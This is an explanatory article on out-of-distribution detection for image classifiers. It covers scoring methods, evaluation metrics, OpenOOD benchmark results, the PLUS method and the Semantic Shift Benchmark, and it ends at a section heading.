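# Why out-of-distribution detectors miss novelty that resembles their training data

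## How out-of-distribution detectors work and how they are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, which it learns from labelled examples. Eventually it will be given a picture that belongs to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of noticing such pictures, so that the system around the classifier can withhold the label, slow down or call a person. The name comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Researchers call pictures of the trained classes in-distribution (ID), or known, and pictures of any other class OOD, or novel.

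Suppose a road classifier has four classes: car, truck, bus and cyclist. It then receives images of a tractor, a kitchen, and a car blurred by rain on the lens. A good detector would flag the tractor and the kitchen but not the car. Current detectors flag kitchens far more often than tractors, and they often wrongly flag blurred cars.

### Why a classifier labels everything

The network first turns a picture into a list of numbers, its features, which serve as an internal description of the image. From the features it computes one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$ for class $k$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

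$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always add up to one, and no output stands for "none of the above". So the classifier has to divide the probability among car, truck, bus and cyclist, and it will probably assign most of it to truck because of the tractor's cab and big wheels.

Ordinary training doesn't correct this, because the training objective rewards only telling the four classes apart. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier for cars and trucks that confidently labels a dog as a truck, because the dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars. Classifiers can be confident even about random noise. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class a probability of 91% on average. They attribute this to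 the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

### A score and a threshold

A detector adds two things to the classifier: a score $S(x)$ for how novel the picture looks, and a threshold $\lambda$. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of such detectors, write the rule as

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} \text{novel} & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ \text{known} & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

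Many papers use the opposite sign, with a high score for known pictures. This only reverses the inequality. In all the formulas below, a high score means "novel".

Designing a detector mostly means choosing $S$. The four scores below are post-hoc, meaning they use an already trained classifier and require no retraining. Two use the classifier's logits and two use its features.

The oldest is the classifier's own confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

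$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$$

The detector treats a picture whose top class gets 55% as stranger than one whose top class gets 99%. As the noise experiment shows, these probabilities are a poor guide to how sure anyone should be of the classification. But detection only requires them to differ between familiar and unfamiliar pictures, and they often do. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. A random CIFAR-10 picture got a higher top probability than a random photograph of a scene 95% of the time.

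Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, pointed out that the softmax throws information away. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so MSP cannot register whether the logits are high or low overall. Their energy score can (the original has an extra temperature setting, here fixed at 1):

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

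Suppose a clear picture of a car produces the logits 12, 7, 5 and 2 for car, truck, bus and cyclist, and the tractor produces 2, 7, 0 and −3. In both cases the top class leads the others by 5, 7 and 10, so MSP is 99.2% for both pictures and cannot separate them. The energies are about −12 and −7, so a threshold at −10 would catch the tractor. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real pictures, in which a CIFAR-10 picture has a top probability of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a photograph of a house number has a top probability of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

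They also show that the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the energy plus the largest logit. For known pictures, the energy tends to be low and the largest logit high, so the two partly cancel, and MSP loses some of the contrast between known and new pictures that energy keeps. Using energy instead of MSP doesn't help if the tractor raises the truck logit as much as a real truck does.

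The other two scores skip the logits and ask how far the picture's features $z$ lie from the features of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how features scatter around those averages. The score is the Mahalanobis distance (strictly, its square) to the closest class:

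$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales the distance so that a deviation counts more in directions where known pictures vary less.

Lee and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with pictures of house numbers as the novel inputs and the threshold set so that 95% of known pictures passed. MSP caught 32% of the house numbers, and the plain distance caught 55%. Adding a small perturbation to each test picture and combining scores from several layers of the network raised that to 96%, so these two additions account for more of the gain than the basic formula does. Zhang and colleagues list Lee and colleagues' paper among those that tuned their settings on test data.

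The Mahalanobis distance treats each class as a Gaussian cloud, all of the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of that assumption on real features and rejected it. Their alternative assumes no shape. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest training picture:

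$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Using the $k$-th nearest neighbour keeps one odd training picture from making a strange input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ on CIFAR-10. Scaling the features also matters, because they found that distances between the raw features of a standard classifier worked badly. The drawback is that the detector has to store the features of the training set and search them for every new picture.

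Later methods mostly modify these ingredients. ReAct caps unusually large values in the feature vector before the classifier computes its logits. ASH deletes a large share of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. Outlier exposure changes the training. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the benchmark, describes how developers add a collection of unrelated pictures and train the network to spread its probabilities evenly across the classes for those pictures.

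The old scores are still used. Li and colleagues, who severely criticize the whole approach, call MSP highly competitive on recent benchmarks, and *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares MSP and energy scores on plant diseases.

### Which differences should raise an alarm

The tractor and the rain-blurred car both differ from the training pictures, but a detector should flag only the tractor. The tractor is a case of semantic shift, meaning that it falls outside the list of classes, so any label will be wrong. The blurred car is a case of covariate shift, in which a known class looks different because of weather, noise, style or the camera, and "car" is still the right label. Zhang and colleagues make the same point with a blurry dog, which a classifier should still label as a dog. They call a test full-spectrum when the detector must accept known classes under covariate shift and reject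 new classes. Some authors call both kinds of shift out-of-distribution.

Which differences count as semantic depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, describe a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognises objects, which should still identify the bed despite the unusual room.

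Ahmed and Courville's larger criticism was of how the field tested its detectors. Researchers usually trained on CIFAR-10 and used an unrelated dataset, such as house numbers or photographs of scenes, as the novel data. Ahmed and Courville argued that low-level image statistics are enough to separate such datasets, so a high score might show only that the detector had learned differences in how the data was collected. They proposed holding out one class of a dataset, training on the rest and testing whether the detector flags the missing class. For a harder version, they used groups of similar classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection: spiders, snakes, fungi, cars and hound dogs. In this version, a detector trained on five kinds of spider has to flag a sixth kind as novel.

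Zhang and colleagues credit that paper with the division into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD pictures show new classes that resemble the known ones, as a tractor resembles a truck. Far-OOD pictures, such as the kitchen, have little in common with the training data in either content or general appearance. Sun and colleagues' 2022 results already showed a gap in detection between the two. They used a CIFAR-10 network trained to place pictures of the same class close together, and again set the threshold to accept 95% of known pictures. Using the nearest-neighbour score, the detector wrongly accepted 2.4% of house numbers but 38.8% of pictures from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes of everyday objects.

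In 2020, Jim Winkens and colleagues tried to measure how close novel data is to the training data. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) explains their measure, the confusion log probability. It is calculated by running an ensemble of classifiers on the novel images, averaging the probability the ensemble gives to each known class, and taking the logarithm. The closer the result is to zero, the more easily classifiers confuse the novel images with the known classes.

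"Near" has no single definition. With handwritten digits as the known set and small pictures of clothing as the novel one, the measure ranges from −7.26 to −7.15. Ignoring the sign, that is above 6.5, the 2022 paper's cut-off for far-OOD. Yang and colleagues class the same pair as near-OOD because the two datasets have similar plain backgrounds. Even within OpenOOD, some test sets are sorted by content and others by how difficult they are for detectors.

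### Measuring a detector

Papers on out-of-distribution detection mostly report two metrics. The invented scores below, for 20 known and 20 novel pictures from the road classifier, illustrate both.

| Score $S(x)$ | Known pictures | Novel pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | | 1 tractor |
| 0.2 | 18 clear pictures of the four classes | |
| 0.3 | | 7 tractors |
| 0.4 | 1 rain-blurred car | |
| 0.5 | 1 rain-blurred car | |
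| 0.6 | | 12 kitchen photographs |

Hendrycks and Gimpel explain that AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen novel picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen known one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

The table contains 20 × 20 = 400 such pairs. The tractor, at 0.1, doesn't score higher than any known picture. The seven pictures at 0.3 each score higher than the 18 clear pictures, which gives 7 × 18 = 126 pairs. The twelve kitchens each score higher than all 20 known pictures, which gives another 12 × 20 = 240. The total is 366 of the 400 pairs, or 91.5%.

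Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough grading scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC above 90% is excellent. But the overall figure is an average of 100% for the kitchens and 79% for the tractors, so the same detector would have scored higher on a test set with a larger share of kitchens.

AUROC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a working detector needs one. FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, the one that gives a 95% true positive rate, and reports the false positive rate there. But authors disagree about which images count as positives.

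OpenOOD v1.5 treats the novel pictures as the positives. It sets the threshold as high as possible while still catching 95% of them, and FPR95 is the percentage of known pictures flagged at that threshold. In the table, 95% of the 20 novel pictures is 19, and a threshold of 0.3 catches all but the lowest-scoring tractor. That threshold also flags both blurred cars, which are 2 of the 20 known pictures, so FPR95 is 10%.

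In many other papers, including those by Liu and Sun and their colleagues, the known pictures are the positives. The threshold is the lowest that still accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the percentage of novel pictures it also accepts. In the table, the detector must accept 19 known pictures, which puts the threshold at 0.5. All eight tractors score below 0.5, so it accepts 8 of the 20 novel pictures, and FPR95 (novel pictures accepted) is 40%.

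The same detector with the same scores can therefore get 10% or 40%, depending on which group counts as positive, and lower is better in both cases. The metric's label does little to show which convention was used. Yang and colleagues treated known pictures as the positives in the first OpenOOD, and version 1.5 reversed this. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share of novel pictures caught when 95% of known ones pass, which here would be 60%. AUROC is the same under either convention, because swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

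The two versions of FPR95 also have different practical uses. An engineer can set a threshold that accepts 95% of known pictures before deployment, as Sun and colleagues do, because this requires only pictures of known classes. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of novel pictures would require a sample of the novel pictures the detector will encounter, which nobody has. This second version measures how often a detector raises false alarms when it catches nearly all novel pictures.

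The scores also depend on which pictures are in the known set. Removing the two blurred cars from the table raises AUROC to 95% and lowers FPR95 (known pictures flagged) to zero and FPR95 (novel pictures accepted) from 40% to 5%. Including those cars had raised the threshold enough to let every tractor through.

AUROC and FPR95 can rank two scores differently. Liu and colleagues compared energy and MSP using CIFAR-10 as the known set and photographs of textures as the novel one. With each threshold set to accept 95% of known images, energy accepted fewer novel images than MSP (53% against 59%), but it had a worse AUROC (85% against 89%).

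Ahmed and Courville also distrusted AUROC because it doesn't account for how rare novelty is. Suppose one picture in a thousand shows a tractor, and a detector catches every tractor while flagging 10% of known pictures. It will raise about a hundred false alarms for each tractor it catches, but its AUROC will still be at least 90%. They instead reported average precision, which falls when false alarms far outnumber correct ones, but most of the field still uses AUROC.

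## The OpenOOD benchmark: forty detectors on the same test

A detector's score depends so much on the test pictures that results from two papers can't show which detector is better unless both used the same pictures. For years, papers commonly used different ones. Zhang and colleagues charted the test sets in more than a hundred papers from the leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. Some researchers had tuned their settings on the same novel pictures they later tested on. Yang and colleagues complained that some papers reported results only on datasets that suited their methods, and that scores on some tests already exceeded 99%, so a further gain of 0.2 points meant little.

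OpenOOD is a code library with fixed test sets, meant for running every detector on the same tests. Yang and colleagues released the first version in 2022, with 35 methods and nine tests. Four of the tests were out-of-distribution tests in the usual sense, one came from industrial defect detection, and four came from open-set recognition, which is the same problem under another name. In open-set recognition, researchers split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. Yang and colleagues had limited computing power, so they ran each method only once.

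Version 1.5, published in a journal in 2024, covers 40 methods and has stricter rules about data. Most later papers compare their results with those from this version, and the scores below come from it unless another source is named.

### The test sets

Version 1.5 has four known sets, each with its own near-OOD and far-OOD pictures.

| Known set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Novel pictures for tuning |
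| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | Same as for ImageNet-200 | Same as for ImageNet-200 | Same as for ImageNet-200 |

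ImageNet-1K is the standard collection of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of 200 of those classes that takes less computing power. Tiny ImageNet also has 200 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues used it as novel data for CIFAR-10 after removing 1,203 pictures whose content overlapped with CIFAR. They removed 1,305 of the scene photographs for the same reason.

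ImageNet's two near sets are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 pictures from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked pictures. The near score is the unweighted average of the results on the two sets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard despite being much smaller.

Many detectors have settings to choose, such as the number of neighbours $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score. OpenOOD picks the setting with the best AUROC on separate validation pictures, whose novel classes don't appear in the test. This fixes the tuning problem, though perhaps not equally well on every dataset. On CIFAR the novel validation pictures come from Tiny ImageNet, a near set. On ImageNet they come from OpenImage-O, a far set, so tuning there may favour settings that suit far-OOD pictures.

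Of the 40 methods, 20 are post-hoc scores, 10 change how the classifier trains, four add outliers (pictures of other classes) to the training data, and six are data augmentation methods, which alter the training pictures to make them more varied. For the three smaller known sets, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, three times per method and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K they used a public pretrained ResNet-50, so the post-hoc results there come from a single network and have no error bars.

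### Results on ImageNet-1K

The table gives AUROC in percent for a selection of detectors on the ResNet-50. MDS is the benchmark's name for the Mahalanobis score, and KNN is the nearest-neighbour score.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MDS | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| KNN | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| MSP | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 95.74 |
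| ASH on a network trained with AugMix | 82.16 | 96.05 |

Zhang and colleagues report standard ImageNet-1K results for 26 post-hoc and training methods, and all 26 do worse on near-OOD than on far-OOD pictures.

MSP's near-OOD score of 76.02 means that in about 24 of 100 random pairs, it rates the known picture as more unusual than the near-OOD one.

MSP looks much worse when judged by its error rate at a working threshold. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, ran it on the same network and test sets and got the same AUROC, with a near-OOD FPR95 of 65.68%. They follow version 1.5's convention, so a threshold set to catch 95 of 100 near-OOD pictures also flags about 66 of 100 known ones, which is too many false alarms for most systems.

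ASH, the best post-hoc score here, lowers that number only to 63. On far-OOD pictures, it lowers false alarms from 51 to 20.

AUROC scores show the same pattern. ASH, a method from 2023, scores 10.5 points higher than MSP, from 2016, on far-OOD pictures but only 2.2 points higher on near-OOD ones. ASH wrongly orders 71% fewer pairs than MSP on far-OOD pictures and 9% fewer on near-OOD pictures. Zhang and colleagues plotted each method's near score against its far score and found that the two rise together, but the near score rises more slowly. They attribute this to near-OOD detection being harder and to developers mostly using far-OOD datasets to design and test their methods. The second reason is easy to believe, since most of the test sets in earlier papers would count as far-OOD under version 1.5.

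### The ranking changes with the network

Scores in the ImageNet table depend on the network and on how a method is implemented, so the table doesn't rank the ideas behind the detectors. The Mahalanobis score gets 55.44 on near-OOD pictures with the ResNet-50, barely better than chance, but Shin and Kim got 79.03 from it with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They also tested MDS++, a 2025 variant that scales the feature vectors to the same length before measuring distances. On the ResNet-50, that change alone raises the near-OOD score to 74.71 and the far-OOD score from 74.10 to 95.13. This fits with Sun and colleagues' finding that distances between raw features work badly.

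ASH, by contrast, does poorly on transformers. Its near score falls to 53.21 on ViT-B/16 and to 46.47, which is below chance, on Swin-T. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed that ASH and ReAct degrade on transformers, and they suspect that most post-hoc scores suit only the convolutional networks their developers had in mind. The two transformers they tested classify about 81% of ImageNet images correctly, against 76% for the ResNet-50, but are not clearly better at detecting novelty.

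The ranking of detectors also depends on the known set. On CIFAR-10, ASH gets a near score of 75.27, well below MSP's 88.03, and the nearest-neighbour detector is the best of the post-hoc methods at 90.64. On ImageNet-1K, the nearest-neighbour detector falls below MSP. RotPred and LogitNorm, which change the training, get near scores above 92 on CIFAR-10 but offer no clear advantage on ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there is no single winner. A published ranking is therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for a different network.

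The best near score on ImageNet-1K, the 82.16 in the table, comes from combining ASH with AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends each clean training picture with altered versions of itself. AugMix adds about 1.5 points to MSP's near score and 4 points to ASH's, although it wasn't developed to improve novelty detection. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training pictures push the network towards features that reflect what a picture shows, and away from accidental patterns that a novel picture might share. On ImageNet-200 the same combination gets 82.87, slightly less than MSP with ordinary training (83.34), so this result doesn't hold on every dataset either.

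### Two exceptions on CIFAR-100

On CIFAR-100, 16 of the 34 methods in the main results reverse the usual order and do better on near-OOD pictures than on far-OOD ones. MSP gets 80.27 on near-OOD pictures and 77.76 on far-OOD ones, and Energy gets 80.91 and 79.77. The distance-based scores mostly keep the usual order. KNN gets 80.18 on near-OOD pictures and 82.40 on far-OOD ones, and MDS gets 58.69 and 69.39.

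This may be because MSP measures only how undecided the classifier is. A new kind of animal may resemble several known animals and split the probability between them, while the classifier may confidently assign a texture to one class. The distance scores would still reflect how far the texture lies from everything in training. The published results don't test this explanation, but they do show that images very unlike the training data aren't always easy to detect.

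The other exception is outlier exposure, which scores 88.30 on near-OOD pictures for CIFAR-100, while no method without outliers scores above 81.05. Its score on far-OOD pictures is an unremarkable 81.41.

The training outliers explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues took the 800 ImageNet classes that aren't in Tiny ImageNet, removed 203 that were related to the CIFAR classes, and used the remaining 597 as training outliers. None of these classes appears in the test, but their pictures closely resemble those in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that outliers help mainly when the novel pictures resemble them, and leave open whether less similar outliers would help.

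How a method uses the outliers evidently matters too, not just similarity. Three other methods trained with the same 597 classes, but their near scores were between 77 and 81, no better than those of methods that used no outliers.

The advantage also shrinks on ImageNet-200. Outlier exposure scores 84.84 there on near-OOD pictures, about one point more than the best post-hoc score, and 89.02 on far-OOD pictures, about five points less than ASH. Zhang and colleagues didn't try it on ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find outliers for 1,000 known classes that don't overlap with the test pictures. A developer of a real system would face a similar difficulty, because choosing useful outliers, ones that resemble the novelty the system will meet, requires knowing roughly what that novelty will be.

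Outlier exposure's results also depend heavily on the data rules. In the 2022 version, its near score on CIFAR-100 was only 63.7, and the classifier's accuracy on known classes fell to 51.4%, compared with 77.1% for the standard network. Yang and colleagues had used the entire Tiny ImageNet training set as outliers, and they acknowledge that not all of it was novel. The classifier was in effect trained to be unsure about some pictures of its own classes. They concluded at the time that extra data seemed unnecessary. With cleaner outliers, the same method has the best near score on both CIFAR sets.

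### Is near-OOD harder by construction?

For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the novel sets by content. Near-OOD pictures show specific objects, as CIFAR does, and far-OOD pictures show digits, textures or whole scenes. They considered ImageNet's 1,000 known classes too diverse to sort the novel sets by content, so they used detector performance instead and put the sets with low scores in the near group.

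This makes the ImageNet result partly circular. If "near" means that detectors do badly, then all 26 methods do worse on near-OOD pictures mostly because of how the pictures were sorted. Zhang and colleagues correctly take the large margin between the two groups as a sign that the groups differ in difficulty, but they used difficulty to form the groups.

The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD changed between versions of OpenOOD. In the first version, published in 2022, Yang and colleagues put iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in the near group for ImageNet and reserved the far group for textures, digits and house numbers. Version 1.5 moved both datasets to the far group. KNN's near-OOD score fell from 80.8 to 71.10 between the two versions, while MSP's rose from 69.3 to 76.02. Part of MSP's rise may come from dropping ImageNet-O, a set built to make MSP fail on a ResNet-50. Near-OOD scores from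 the two versions therefore aren't comparable.

The objection doesn't account for the whole result. Detectors developed since Zhang and colleagues fixed the groups in 2023 weren't used to select the near sets, but they still do worse on them, so the gap doesn't only reflect the weaknesses of older detectors. Shin and Kim tested fDBD, a 2024 method based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and got 76.63 on near-OOD pictures and 92.78 on far-OOD ones with the ResNet-50. For MDS++ the gap is 20 points.

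But this only shows that the sets are hard, not that they are hard because the new classes resemble the known ones. The evidence for that is mixed on CIFAR, where the sorting into near- and far-OOD didn't depend on detectors. On CIFAR-10, 32 of 34 methods do worse on near-OOD pictures than on far-OOD ones, but the gap for MSP is only 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-100, about half the methods do worse on near-OOD pictures.

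The CIFAR grouping also tests resemblance only loosely. Bottles and apples count as near-OOD for CIFAR-10, although neither looks much like an airplane or a truck. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are both subsets of one larger collection of small pictures, so they differ in little besides their classes, whereas the house numbers and textures in the far group also differ from CIFAR in their low-level statistics. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included a set from the same source as the known data in every near group. This addresses Ahmed and Courville's criticism of unrelated test sets, but it means the gap between near and far results reflects differences in both class and low-level statistics.

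OpenOOD is good evidence that every detector tested often misses some kinds of novelty, but weaker evidence that they miss it because it resembles the training data. Testing that explanation requires novel classes whose similarity to the known classes is graded without using any detector's score.

### A score computed inside the predicted class

Shin and Kim start from an explanation of why detectors miss near-OOD pictures. Some directions in a network's feature space are characteristic of particular classes. A kitchen photograph that the classifier labels "truck" mostly fails to activate the truck directions, so it is abnormal by almost any overall measure. A tractor labelled "truck" activates them about as strongly as a real truck does. Standard scores measure how unusual a picture is overall, and by that measure the tractor is normal.

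Their method, PLUS, therefore checks whether the picture varies in the way that members of its predicted class do. It adds a signal to an existing detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. The preparation uses only known training pictures:

1. Take each picture's feature vector from the layer just before the logits and scale it to length one. Call the result $x$.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Here the dictionary has 6,144 directions, each belonging to one artificial neuron, and each picture may use at most 32 of them.
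3. For each class $c$, average the activity of every neuron over the training pictures of that class and keep the 16 most active ones.
4. Convert the 16 directions into perpendicular axes of length one, which form the columns of a matrix $Q_c$. These axes span the class's own small subspace.
5. Project up to 300 training pictures of the class onto the axes, and record their average $\mu_c$ and their covariance $\Sigma_c$.

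Fixing the 16 neurons in advance matters because the active neurons vary so much from picture to picture. On ViT-B/16, the active sets for two pictures of the same class overlap by only about 9%. Without fixed axes, there would be no common coordinates for comparing one picture of a truck with another.

When a new picture arrives, the classifier predicts a class $\hat c$ as usual. PLUS projects the picture onto the axes of that class and measures how far it lies from the class average:

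$$u = Q_{\hat c}^\top (x-b) - \mu_{\hat c}, \qquad z(x) = u^\top \Sigma_{\hat c}^{-1} u$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset that the autoencoder learns. The formula is again a squared Mahalanobis distance, but unlike the version by Lee and colleagues, it uses only 16 directions, chosen for the predicted class, and a separate covariance matrix for each class.

Using a separate covariance for each class can make a large difference. Suppose that along one axis, trucks have a standard deviation of 1, while the pooled within-class standard deviation for all known classes is 3. If a tractor is 3 units from the average truck along that axis, the axis adds $(3/3)^2 = 1$ to the squared distance under a shared covariance, which is an ordinary amount, but $(3/1)^2 = 9$ under the trucks' own covariance.

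The last step combines $z$ with the score $s_A$ of an existing detector $A$. The two have different scales, so PLUS subtracts from each its mean and divides by its standard deviation, both measured on correctly classified known pictures held out for validation:

$$S(x) = \frac{s_A(x)-\nu_A}{\tau_A} + 0.5\,\frac{z(x)-\nu_z}{\tau_z}$$

Shin and Kim use a weight of 0.5 for every detector and network, and say they fixed it in advance without tuning. The extra computation takes less than a millionth of a second per picture, at most 0.2% of the time the classifier typically needs.

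### What PLUS gains and where it stops

Shin and Kim added PLUS to 18 post-hoc detectors on seven networks trained on ImageNet-1K and tested them on the near and far sets of OpenOOD v1.5. AUROC on the near sets rose in all 126 combinations of detector and network. The average gain ranged from 3.1 points on Wide-ResNet50-2 to 7.8 on ConvNeXt-B.

The averages somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the largest gains went to detectors that had failed on a given network. ASH on Swin-T rose by 24 points, from 46.47 to 70.79, but still scored worse than plain MSP. The best score on each network is a better guide. Each figure in the table is the highest AUROC among the 18 detectors, and the first three networks are the ones OpenOOD uses.

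| Network | Best far, detector alone | Best near, detector alone | Best near, with PLUS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 95.74 | 78.17 | 81.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.29 | 80.07 | 81.47 |
| Swin-T | 93.67 | 79.70 | 81.59 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.28 | 73.12 | 75.20 |
| Wide-ResNet50-2 | 95.42 | 80.72 | 81.96 |
| MaxViT-T | 93.80 | 80.96 | 81.84 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93.88 | 82.96 | 84.95 |

On the three main networks, the best detectors alone score 78 to 80 on near-OOD pictures and 93 to 96 on far-OOD ones. Adding PLUS raises the best near-OOD scores by 1.4 to 3.2 points, but none exceeds 82. AugMix with ASH had already reached 82.16 on a ResNet-50 in version 1.5, so the best near-OOD score on that architecture hasn't improved. The comparison isn't quite fair, because AugMix requires retraining the classifier and PLUS doesn't.

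The gain looks even smaller when the threshold is set to catch 95% of near-OOD pictures. On the ResNet-50, PLUS reduces the number of known pictures that MSP wrongly flags from 66 in 100 to 63, and the number that ASH wrongly flags from 63 to 61. On the smaller ResNet-18, MSP's false-positive rate at this threshold (FPR95) rises slightly with PLUS, from 69.88% to 70.53%, although its AUROC improves by 2.5 points.

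The near-OOD average also combines two datasets with very different scores. MSP on the ResNet-50 has an AUROC of 79.95 on NINCO but 72.09 on SSB-hard. The best SSB-hard result with PLUS on that network is 78.54.

Shin and Kim took some care to find out where the gain comes from. Starting from MDS++ on the ResNet-50, which has a near score of 74.71, they varied the two ingredients separately:

- The full method, with class-specific directions and a separate covariance for each class, gets 78.22.
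- The same directions with one shared covariance get 74.79.
- Separate covariances in 16 random directions get 74.47.

So on this network, neither ingredient helps without the other. On the two transformers, the class-specific directions still provide part of the gain with a shared covariance.

The autoencoder seems less important. Shin and Kim also found the 16 directions by principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the pictures of a class vary most. This does slightly better on both transformers and worse on the ResNet-50, and the two methods' averages over all seven networks are nearly identical, at 79.70 and 79.73. Shin and Kim prefer the autoencoder because its worst result is better.

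They also checked whether adding a second existing detector would help as much as adding PLUS. On every network, the average gain was smaller. Adding PLUS to a pair of detectors also improved the near score for all 714 pairs they tried. This is good evidence that the signal contains information the other scores lack.

It is less clear that the signal is specific to near-OOD pictures, as Shin and Kim's explanation implies. Adding PLUS to MSP on the ResNet-50 raises the far score by 4.4 points and the near score by 3.3. Across all detectors, networks and far sets, PLUS improved detection in 321 of 378 cases. The losses were at most 1.8 points and were mostly on the texture photographs, which contain no objects and so deviate little along the axes of the predicted class. The simplest reading is that most existing scores ignore how each class varies, and that including this variation helps detect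 novelty in general.

ConvNeXt-B is the only network with scores clearly above 82. On it, GEN, a score based on how spread out the classifier's probabilities are, reaches 82.96 without PLUS and 84.95 with it. The network contributes more to that result than PLUS does, since GEN without PLUS reaches 76.85 on the ResNet-50. Even this best combination, when set to catch 95 of 100 near-OOD pictures, also flags about 53 of 100 known ones.

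## New classes graded by their similarity to known ones

OpenOOD does not establish whether detectors miss new classes because those classes resemble known ones. In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) built the Semantic Shift Benchmark (SSB), which grades new classes by their similarity to known ones without running a detector. Three of its parts, covering birds, cars and aircraft, each divide the classes of an existing photo collection into known and new ones. The fourth uses the ImageNet-1K classes as the known ones and takes new classes from the larger ImageNet-21K.

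### How the Semantic Shift Benchmark ranks new classes

The bird part measures visual similarity most directly. It uses a collection of 200 species in which every photograph has labels for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues counted how often each attribute occurs in each species, which gives a list of 312 frequencies per species, and scaled each list to length one. The similarity of a new species $u$ to the known ones is then its overlap with the most similar known species $c$:

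$$\text{sim}(u) = \max_{c}\; m_u \cdot m_c$$

Here $m_u$ and $m_c$ are the scaled lists. With 100 species known, they sorted the other 100 by this number into easy, medium and hard groups, with the most similar species in the hard group. They tried a million random divisions into known and new species and kept the one with the hardest new species. The test is therefore deliberately difficult, but they chose the division using only the attributes.

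The aircraft labels give manufacturer, family and variant. A new aircraft class is easy if its manufacturer has no known classes, medium if its manufacturer is known but its family is new, and hard if it is a new variant of a known family. If the Airbus A330-200 is known, the A330-300 is a hard new class. The car labels give make, model, body type and year. A new car class is hard if it differs from a known class only in year, medium if it differs in body type, and easy if it differs in model. Vaze and colleagues call the car groups the most troublesome to define, because cars with similar names don't always look similar.

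ImageNet's classes form a tree, in which "elephant" sits below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal". The distance $d(u,c)$ between two classes is the number of steps between them along the tree, and each new class gets the sum of its distances to all 1,000 known classes:

$$D(u) = \sum_{c} d(u,c)$$

Vaze and colleagues sorted the new classes by this sum and selected an easy set and a hard set of 1,000 classes each. OpenOOD's SSB-hard comes from the hard set.

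The sum of distances is a cruder measure than the one for birds. Suppose a new class is 2 steps from one known class and 20 steps from each of the other 999, for a total of 19,982. Another is 15 steps from all 1,000, for a total of 15,000. The second counts as harder, although only the first has a close relative that a classifier could mistake it for.

### Detection falls as new classes get closer

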